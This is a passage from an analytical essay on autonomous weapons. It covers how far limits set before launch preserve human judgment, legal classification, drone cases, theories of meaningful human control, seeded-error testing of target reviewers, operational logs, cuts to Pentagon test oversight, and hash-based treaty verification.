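| Judgment that destroying the formation would stop an attack on the brigade | Doubtful: scattered tanks may be hiding, or preparing to regroup |

All four limits can therefore work as designed even after most of the reasons for the attack have lapsed. A clock, a counter and a position fix are enough to enforce the limits on time, number and area, but someone has to look again to find out whether the reasons still apply.

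The swarm's legal classification has also changed without any change to its software. On September 4, the Chair of the Geneva talks recorded the group's understanding that "specific group of targets" in its definition means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system picks objects within it, the system counts as autonomous. Drones sent against one formation would not count as autonomous at launch, but they would once they began searching for any tank in the area.

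Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the first plan would be responsible for any unlawful attacks during that hunt.

Artillery has the same problem, as defenders can point out, since gunners also fire at places where scouts saw the enemy some time ago. But if the enemy has left, the shells will mostly land in an empty field, whereas a swarm will keep searching until it finds something that resembles a tank. If a column of refugees has moved into the field, however, the shells will hit them, while drones looking for tanks will probably fly on.

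The commander could turn some of the outdated judgments into conditions for calling off the attack. The drones might attack only if they find at least five tanks within 500 metres of one another, and otherwise return or disable themselves. This would protect the villages in the example but let the tanks escape. Such conditions work for assumptions that a sensor can check, but the commander cannot write one for whether a tank's crew is trying to surrender unless the drones can recognise surrender reliably.

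### A warship at sea and a vehicle in a town

Whether limits can guarantee lawful attacks depends heavily on the kind of target. The law of war allows attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and military radars, and on civilian objects that have become military objectives through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's working paper argues that autonomous weapons are much safer to use against the first group. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same throughout, so a weapon that recognises it correctly would still attack it unlawfully, whereas a warship would not switch to civilian use before the strike.

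The ICRC wants governments to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. Earlier drafts in Geneva contained this restriction, but it had disappeared by July 2026, and the ICRC asked governments to restore it. The restriction would make autonomous weapons less useful militarily. For example, an army whose enemy fights from pickup trucks could not use autonomous weapons against the trucks, although many of the trucks would be lawful targets.

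The restriction also addresses distinction much better than proportionality. A tank remains a military object when it parks beside a school, but attacking it there may be disproportionate. Suppose a tank could be in any of 100 positions in and around a town. An attack would harm no civilians in 90 of them, but the commander should expect three deaths at each of the eight positions beside houses and 40 at each of the two beside a crowded shelter. On average, an attack would kill about one civilian. A commander who thinks one death is proportionate to destroying a tank might approve the mission on that average, even though attacks at ten of the positions would kill more civilians and those beside the shelter would be plainly excessive.

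A single judgment made before launch can cover every attack only if it holds for the worst case within the limits set for the weapon, or if the weapon can recognise the bad cases and hold fire. A judgment about attacking a warship far from land comes close to meeting this standard. The ship's military value changes slowly, nearly everyone on board is a combatant, and a commander can keep the weapon well away from ports and shipping lanes. The ship might still surrender or be carrying prisoners. In a town, the worst case is much worse than the average, and it changes as civilians move, such as when a family shelters in a cellar.

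Defenders can fairly answer that the law judges commanders by what they could reasonably expect when they decided. If a drone hit the shelter despite a commander's careful estimate, the result would be a tragedy but not necessarily a crime. They can also fairly say that the military advantage of a mission may be greater than the sum of its individual strikes. But the law also requires people to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. This duty has no practical effect if the commander chooses a weapon that nobody can watch or recall. A careful commander should count this against the weapon when deciding whether to use it in a town.

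People are the hardest targets to judge in advance because their status can change in seconds. A soldier who is a lawful target at noon may be lying wounded and legally protected a moment later. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations, and it proposes a ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence. A sealed military tunnel might be an exception, but even there someone may surrender.

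### Weapons that lose their link

Radio jamming limits what an operator can see or stop, so the more an enemy jams, the more the attack depends on what people decided before the link failed. How much this matters depends on whether an operator had already chosen the target.

Many drones in Ukraine now carry terminal guidance, software that steers the drone onto an operator-selected target in the last part of the flight. The American Switchblade 600 can also pursue a selected target after losing its data link. At 100 km per hour, a drone covers its final kilometre in 36 seconds, so the operator's judgment is about half a minute old on impact and concerns one vehicle that the operator saw on video. In that time, a bystander might walk up, or the software might lose the vehicle behind a tree and pick up a different one. Other guided weapons carry similar risks.

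In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security reported that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but that a drone that lost its signal could adjust its flight path, identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. It could therefore choose among the aircraft in a group. The attack was about as favourable a case for advance judgment as a land war offers, because parked warplanes are military by nature, stand inside a military perimeter and cannot move into a village within minutes.

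According to Just Security, Russia's V2U can reportedly attack without an operator choosing the target. If that is right, someone chooses only where and when to launch it, and perhaps what it should look for. The description originally came from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless but also has unusually good access to the wreckage. Wreckage can reveal a camera, a computer and stored software, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the drone attacks the right target. There appears to be no public count of what V2Us have hit when flying unaided.

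An earlier case shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish what a weapon did by itself, since a destroyed truck would look the same whether or not a human operator had carried out the strike. A 2021 UN report described possible autonomous use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone acted autonomously and says that a human operator is meant to carry out such strikes.

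Jamming can weaken the limits set before launch. A drone needs its position to stay inside its assigned area, and if an enemy blocks satellite navigation, it may have to estimate that position from the terrain below. A time limit is less vulnerable because a clock works without a signal.

Commanders still make an important choice before launch about what the weapon should do if the link fails. They could let it finish attacking a target an operator has already selected, and have it return or disable itself if no one has selected a target. That would keep most of the benefit of terminal guidance without letting a lost signal turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. A force under heavy jamming would lose many drones this way, and its commanders would face pressure to change the setting.

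### What counts as control

Scholars disagree about whether setting limits before launch amounts to human control. Merel Ekelhof, who studied how armed forces select targets, gives the best support for the view that it does. Ekelhof (2019) argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that control over force is spread across the targeting process rather than held by whoever releases the weapon. Even in conventional air operations, a pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates that other people have chosen and checked, without being able to assess the target independently.

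This is a convincing description of military practice, and it corrects the common picture of one person deciding when to fire. But spreading control among many people does not guarantee that together they exercise enough of it. In the tank example, the scouts identified the formation, the staff estimated the harm, the commander set the limits and the operator launched the drones. All of them may have done their jobs well, but nobody judged whether to attack a lone tank beside a clinic, because that possibility arose after the launch.

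In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control that do not depend on the stage at which people are involved. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under "tracing", its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their moral responsibility for its effects. The account adapts a theory of free will in which people control an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons.

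A weapon can pass this test with nobody watching it, so the account is compatible with judgment before launch, but the test is demanding. The commander in the tank example wanted to stop an attack on the brigade and to spare civilians. If the tanks have given up and are hiding among houses, both reasons count against striking. The drones still respond to the shape of a tank, so they fail to track the commander's reasons even though they stay within every limit. A weapon hunting warships in the open ocean would do much better, because a ship there that matches the target shape is nearly always one the commander has reason to attack.

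The account's main weakness is its difficulty of application. The designer, the commander and a government lawyer may have different reasons, and the account does not easily settle whose should prevail. Testers also cannot measure responsiveness to reasons directly, but they could present a weapon with cases in which a good commander would hold fire and count how often the weapon does.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examine 28 air-defence systems and several accidents, and argue that decades of using such weapons have already lowered the standard for human control. As machines took over more of the work, operators kept a minimal and sometimes meaningless role, which armed forces came to accept. Bode and Watts see this history as evidence that people get used to having less control, whereas defenders of current policy often cite air defence as proof that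 people can safely rely on limits set in advance.

The Patriot's history fits this account, since the US Army first told crews to avoid the automatic mode and later came to rely on it. It is less clear that a higher standard ever existed for guns that must stop a missile within seconds. The argument matters most for new weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that states should decide for themselves on the specific forms and methods of human control. If they do, the practices their forces grow used to will largely determine what counts as human control.

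These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ekelhof describes where decisions happen, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a standard for whether those decisions still control what the weapon does. By that standard, limits set before launch can amount to control when the weapon hunts a warship but not when it hunts the scattered tanks, even if the same staff followed the same process for both.

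### Who takes the blame

When an attack goes wrong, whoever was nearest may get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that, just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the design of the automated systems had left them confused about what was happening. Elish chose cases that illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is.

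If one of the drones in the tank example hits a lorry full of farm workers, the operator is the easiest person to identify, because the operator launched it. But the operator may not have chosen the area or the duration, and had no way to intervene. The December 2025 draft provides that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines and that states must ensure individual accountability. These principles are sound because they stop a government from blaming the software, but they also oblige investigators to find a person and don't prevent them from choosing the most junior one.

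If judgment before launch is to replace judgment during the attack, responsibility should shift to whoever makes that earlier judgment. The commander who allowed the swarm to search for 30 minutes, knowing that tanks can scatter in ten, should answer for that decision. But the commander can become a crumple zone too. A commander who relied on a stated error rate of one in 1,000 should not take all the blame if the developers never tested the software among farm vehicles, or if the testers found the problem and nobody told the commander.

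## What evidence would show that judgment is being exercised

When an attack goes wrong, investigators can hold the right person responsible only if they can establish what that person knew and did. A defence ministry needs the same kind of evidence before that happens, to find out whether its policy on human judgment works.

| Question | Evidence that would count | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
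| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the design allow judgment? | Seconds available for a decision, information on the screen, time an abort takes to work | Engineers, independent testers, lawyers who review new weapons | People may not use what the design offers |
| Do trained crews show judgment? | Share of planted errors they catch, and of sound targets they wrongly reject, under realistic conditions | Test units, ideally from outside the weapon programme | Crews know that someone is testing them |
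| Did people exercise judgment in operations? | Logs of what they opened, decided and changed, compared with what was really there | The force itself, inspectors, outside auditors | Logs record what people did, not what they thought |

Evidence about a weapon's design can rule out judgment, for example by showing that the screen never displays the area around a target, but it cannot establish that operators exercise judgment. Good test results are not enough either, because crews might use live video well in tests but, six months into a war, approve targets without playing it.

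### Why an override rate proves little

An override rate, the share of nominated targets that reviewers reject, does not by itself show that they are exercising judgment. An armed force may still cite it as evidence, because any system that logs approvals can produce one. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 40 of the wrong ones and, out of caution, 95 of the correct ones. Another reviewer rejects 135 at random without looking at any of them. Both have an override rate of 13.5%.

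| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 40 of 50 | about 7 of 50 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 95 of 950 | about 128 of 950 |
| Override rate | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | about 43 |

An auditor who saw only the override rate could not tell the two reviewers apart, even though the random reviewer approves more than four times as many wrong targets as the other.

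Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. If a software update cut the number of wrong nominations from 50 to 10, the careful reviewer, working as before, would reject 8 wrong nominations and 99 correct ones. The rate would fall from 13.5% to 10.7%, but growing complacency could produce the same fall.

A very low rejection rate can show that a reviewer is approving nominations with little scrutiny, but a high rate can't prove that the reviewer is exercising judgment. If testers know that about 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and the reviewer rejects only 20, the reviewer must have approved at least about 30 wrong targets.

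To assess a reviewer, an auditor needs to know what share of wrong nominations the reviewer rejects and what share of correct ones. The careful reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong nominations and 10% of the correct ones, while the random reviewer rejects 13.5% of each. Calculating either share requires knowing which nominations were wrong, and in a war people often never find out. In a test, the testers know which nominations are wrong because they inserted the errors themselves.

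### Seeded-error tests

In a seeded-error test, testers mix wrong target nominations with sound ones and count how many of the wrong ones the crew catches. They might label a former naval building as still in use, while leaving a different database with a newer photograph that shows a playground there. A reviewer who finds the photograph and rejects the target has shown judgment. If the testers leave no evidence of the error for the crew to find, a miss shows only that the crew lacked information, which is worth knowing but is a different fault from a failure of judgment.

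How many seeded errors testers need depends on how sure they want to be. If a crew misses a share *m* of errors, its chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*) to the power *n*. A crew that misses 5% has just under a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row. So if a crew catches all 59, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses less than 5%. To show with the same confidence that it misses less than 1%, the crew would have to catch 299 in a row.

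A test that allows no misses often fails good crews. A crew that misses only 2% of errors would miss at least one of 59 seeded errors about 70% of the time. Testers can allow one miss if they seed 93 errors, or two if they seed 124, and still support the claim that the crew's miss rate is below 5%. But they must fix the allowance in advance and limit retakes. A crew that misses 5% of errors has about a 39% chance of passing the 59-error test at least once in ten attempts.

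The testers must also count the sound nominations that the crew rejects, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. A good team result can hide a weak reviewer. If ten reviewers share 59 seeded errors, each sees about six, and a reviewer who misses 30% of errors still has a 12% chance of catching all six.

The results apply to operations only if the test resembles them, and the rarity of errors is the condition that takes the most time to reproduce. If two nominations in 100 are wrong, a test with 59 errors needs 2,950 nominations, or 492 hours of review at ten minutes each. A test with 299 errors takes almost 2,500 hours. If the testers make every fifth nomination wrong, 59 errors take only 49 hours, but reviewers who see an error every 50 minutes will probably stay more alert than they would after a week without one.

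Workload, fatigue and time limits are easier to reproduce. Testers can schedule trials in the last hours of a night shift, give reviewers the other duties they would have in a headquarters, and put a superior who wants more targets in the room. For an operator-supervised weapon, they can disconnect the launchers, feed false tracks into the real console, and give the supervisor exactly as much time as the weapon would allow. They should measure the time until the weapon stops, because a correct refusal can take effect too late to save anyone.

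Crews who know they are being tested will try harder. Testers can address this by hiding the seeded errors in months of routine exercises without saying when they will appear. Crews may then become more suspicious in general, but the test is still valid if they stay just as suspicious in operations.

Testers could insert wrong targets among real nominations during a war, with a software lock to keep the inserted targets from reaching a weapon. This would give the best evidence, but it would take reviewers' time away from real targets. If the lock failed, the force might also bomb a place that testers had deliberately chosen as a wrong target.

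### Behaviour and the feeling of control

It would be much easier to ask operators whether they felt in control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared such answers with what people did. Its questions were based on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of human control, but it studied cars, not weapons.

In a simulator, 24 drivers repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a rural road. They did one run by hand and eight in which automation helped to steer. In each automated run, the automation silently failed and headed for a motorcyclist. The drivers knew that the system could cause collisions and that they had to intervene. In half of these runs, the driver and the automation steered together. In the other half, the automation steered until the driver applied enough force to the wheel to take over. After each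 run, drivers rated feelings such as control and responsibility from 1 to 10.

Drivers reacted faster when they steered together with the automation. But slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that a late reaction may require a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control.

The researchers had predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings, and the data confirmed only one. Drivers were more likely to feel that the car understood their intentions when they and the automation steered against each other less, but the automation was following a fixed path regardless of their intentions.

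The drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's students and researchers, and George and colleagues present the results only as preliminary evidence for their method. Failures were also common, with one in every automated run. Still, the study is a good reason not to accept a crew's confidence as proof of control. Testers should measure when operators notice a problem and whether they stop it in time. The ratings and comments help explain why. For instance, some drivers complained that the wheel pushed against what they were trying to do, a fault engineers can fix.

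### Records from real operations

Software can log most of what an operator does at a screen. Five kinds of record are especially relevant.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision time | Approvals too quick for any real check | A long delay may only be an interruption |
| Information opened before approval | Whether the reviewer looked beyond the software's label | People can open a file without reading it |
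| Reason given | Which facts the person relied on | People can paste in the same sentence every time |
| Settings changed | Who widened the search area, lowered a threshold or switched to automatic mode | A bad default that nobody touches leaves no entry |
| Outcome of the strike | Whether the target was what the reviewer thought | The damage report may not identify the people inside, and a rejected target has no outcome |

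The Patriot's broad threat criteria were a default setting in 2003, so a log of changed settings might have contained nothing unusual on the day a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado. Investigators therefore need a copy of all the settings in force at the time of an incident, including those that nobody had changed.

Like evidence about design, logs are better for showing that judgment was absent than that it was present. If a reviewer approves a target four seconds after opening a file with a 30-second video, the log shows that they did not watch the whole video. But a record that the video played to the end does not show that the reviewer was watching it.

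Patterns across many decisions can reveal more than a single decision can. If reviewers open the newest image for nine targets in ten at the start of a shift and four in ten at the end, their commander can see that checking has declined without knowing whether any target was wrong. Logs can also show whether test results still apply. If crews took eight minutes over each nomination in tests but take 40 seconds in a war, their test scores no longer indicate how many errors they catch.

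An audit can address the main weakness of the override rate. Independent analysts, with plenty of time and fresh sources, would reassess random samples of the nominations that reviewers approved and of those they rejected. In the example above, they should find wrong targets in about 30% of the careful reviewer's rejections and 1% of the approvals. For the random reviewer, who does not look at the nominations, they should find about 5% in both groups.

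Rejected target nominations are the best place to look for evidence of judgment, although an army at war has little interest in studying targets it has decided not to strike. Analysts studying these rejections also need sources that the reviewers did not have. If they rely on the same outdated file, they will repeat the reviewers' mistake and record that they agree with the decision.

An article in The Cove proposes keeping a record of every strike that originates from a decision-support system's recommendation. The record would list the software model, the confidence score, what people had verified, and any doubts about the training data, such as an unknown origin. Units would pass these records up so that the army could revise its doctrine. The article also proposes that a second person approve strikes above a set level of expected harm, and that the commander repeat the main facts about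 the recommendation aloud before authorising a strike.

In the article's scenario, the commander has 90 seconds, so anything people must say or write down takes time away from judgment, while automatic logging does not. But reviewers will adapt to whatever auditors count. If auditors count opened files, for example, reviewers can click through every file. Auditors should therefore vary what they examine and keep sampling the decisions themselves.

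### What the rules require and who can check

The Pentagon's directive provides for evidence about design and testing, but very little about the decisions people make in operations. Even weapons exempt from the senior review must undergo realistic testing. After a software change, the Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. It doesn't specifically require tests of whether crews still catch the software's errors, although an update can change which errors the software makes.

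The Pentagon's test office sets standards for collecting data on weapons in service. The directive also requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit, but it does not require a record of what each operator saw and decided. The test office could probably add this requirement under its existing powers. The department wants programmes to watch for changes in use that could contribute to failures, and it counts human error and faulty human-machine interaction as causes of failure. The target-selection records in the Senate committee's bill would help an auditor understand the software, but would not show whether anyone had questioned it.

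Many governments also review the legality of new weapons, as Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties. A review can establish that a weapon is lawful to use in some circumstances, but it takes place before the weapon enters service, so it can't show what crews will do later. Boulanin writes in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that these assessments demand significant technical and financial resources, which gives states a strong reason to share information. The Cove's article raises the question of whether lawyers should review decision-support software again when its developers retrain or replace the model.

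The December 2025 Geneva draft from the GGE on LAWS calls for legal reviews and encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily. Its firmer requirement is that states "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations. But the draft does not require the logs such an investigation would depend on, and it does not provide for international inspectors. A strike that someone approved without looking would never count as an incident if it happened to hit the right target.

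The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is the US body best placed to demand better evidence. Congress created it in 1983 to oversee weapons testing independently. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut its staff. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, the office had 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Its oversight list fell from 265 weapon programmes to 173.

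On those figures, the load rose only from 3.0 to 3.8 programmes per post because the office had dropped 92 programmes. If it had kept them, the load would have been 5.9. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

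Warren and Norcross (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, objected to the cuts in a letter to the Secretary. They put the number of civilian posts before the cuts at 126, which would make the loss larger. They also noted that only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes were on the oversight list in February 2026. Test officials fear that the services could use the fast track to avoid some testing. Gallego (2026) had already asked the Secretary in June what would limit the risks if a revised directive compressed testing.

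The services must test their weapons whether or not the office oversees them, but the cuts leave more of that testing to organisations that want the weapon to pass. Forty-five people could hardly supervise seeded-error tests of thousands of nominations each across 173 programmes, although only some of those programmes involve autonomous weapons.

Outsiders can also check less now. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon said it did this to strengthen operational security, according to POGO, a watchdog group that found the files still online in mid-August and republished them. Security is a good reason to keep the details of a seeded-error test secret, because a list of the errors that crews miss would help an enemy, but it is a much weaker reason to conceal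 whether the crews passed.

### Checks between states

A government can examine its own crews and logs, but a rival can only observe from outside. The same drone can attack on an operator's command or choose a target itself, and a single software setting may determine which it does. Inspecting the software would not solve this problem, because armed forces would consider it far too intrusive and could quickly load a different version after passing an inspection.

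Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards. Their scheme is for a treaty under which a person must select every target, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming projectiles. It relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The scheme works as follows:

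1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of their hands on the controls, the commands they gave, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores only the record's hash and the time of the command to attack.
3. The console sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
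4. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes at regular visits.
5. If they later suspect that a weapon chose its own target, they ask the state for the record and calculate its hash again. It must match, and the command must have come before the shot.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that inspectors could choose attacks to examine at random or in response to suspicious signs, such as reactions that seem too fast for a person. They would examine the records months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

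The delay addresses only part of the objection about secrecy. A year-old video no longer reveals where troops are, but it still reveals how well a sensor works at night and how crews choose targets. A state could release only selected details, but inspectors would then find it harder to judge the rest. Altmann acknowledges that nobody knows whether states would agree to hand over their records.

Forgery is a more serious problem. A matching hash proves that nobody altered the record after the console sealed it, but not that the record was true when it was sealed. Someone could stage the video, or sit at the console and press a button for every target the software picks. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. Random checks would make large-scale faking risky. If 5% of a state's records were fakes, a random sample of 59 would have a 95%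 chance of including at least one. The inspectors would still have to recognise the fake, and a weapon without a glass box would leave no records to sample.

Attack drones that destroy themselves on impact need a different arrangement. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, and accepts that the rules for this still need work. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link at that point, so an honest state could be unable to prove that an operator had chosen the target.

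A genuine record proves that someone gave a command, but not that they exercised judgment. Because the record preserves what the operator saw and when, inspectors could also check it for signs of judgment. If one operator approved 40 targets in 40 seconds, the record would satisfy a treaty that required only a human command, but it would also show that nobody could have assessed the targets.

Later proposals look for evidence in the weapon itself or in its behaviour. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests inspecting only the relevant parts of a system to check whether they contain AI chips and what those chips control. Hashes and anti-tamper measures would then protect the approved code. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) proposes examining reaction speeds, swarm sizes and drone wreckage. A downed drone with no means of receiving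 commands very probably operated by itself. Kallenborn also warns that encryption and self-destruct mechanisms can defeat such an examination.

Some of these clues are less reliable than they look. Kallenborn regards the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a weapon lacks autonomy, but the Harpy has attacked radars without an operator choosing them since the early 1990s, long before such chips existed. Swarm size doesn't establish whether weapons are autonomous either, since one person directed more than 100 vehicles in the DARPA trials. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a broader plan for states to share military AI code and logs under privacy protections and to monitor the computing power used for military AI. That might reveal a large development programme, but not whether an operator selected a particular target.

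Political conditions for any of this are poor. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new arms agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

States don't always insist on verification, however. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because they promise a larger military advantage, so each side has more reason to suspect the other of cheating.

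How much doubt to accept is partly a political choice. War on the Rocks recounts that in the nuclear test ban talks, the numbers proposed reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, not a technical finding. The resulting treaty left out underground tests, which would have needed the most intrusive checks. Governments could likewise begin by checking remotely operated drones, whose attacks they already record, and leave air-defence guns for later.

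Militaries could also start keeping sealed records without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold hashes of the recordings and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. If the force that flew the Kargu-2 in Libya had kept sealed records, it could have produced them when UN experts raised the possibility that the drone had attacked people by itself.
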